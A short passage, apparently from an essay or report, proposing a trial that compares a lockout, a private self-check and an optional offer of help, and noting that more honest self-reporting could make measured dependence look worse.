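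Neither these designs nor the claim that limits cause hiding has been tested. A trial could compare a lockout, a private self-check and an optional offer of help, measuring both dependence and concealment in each group. If people with the self-check admitted to more use than those with the lockout, their dependence might look worse at first because they were more honest.
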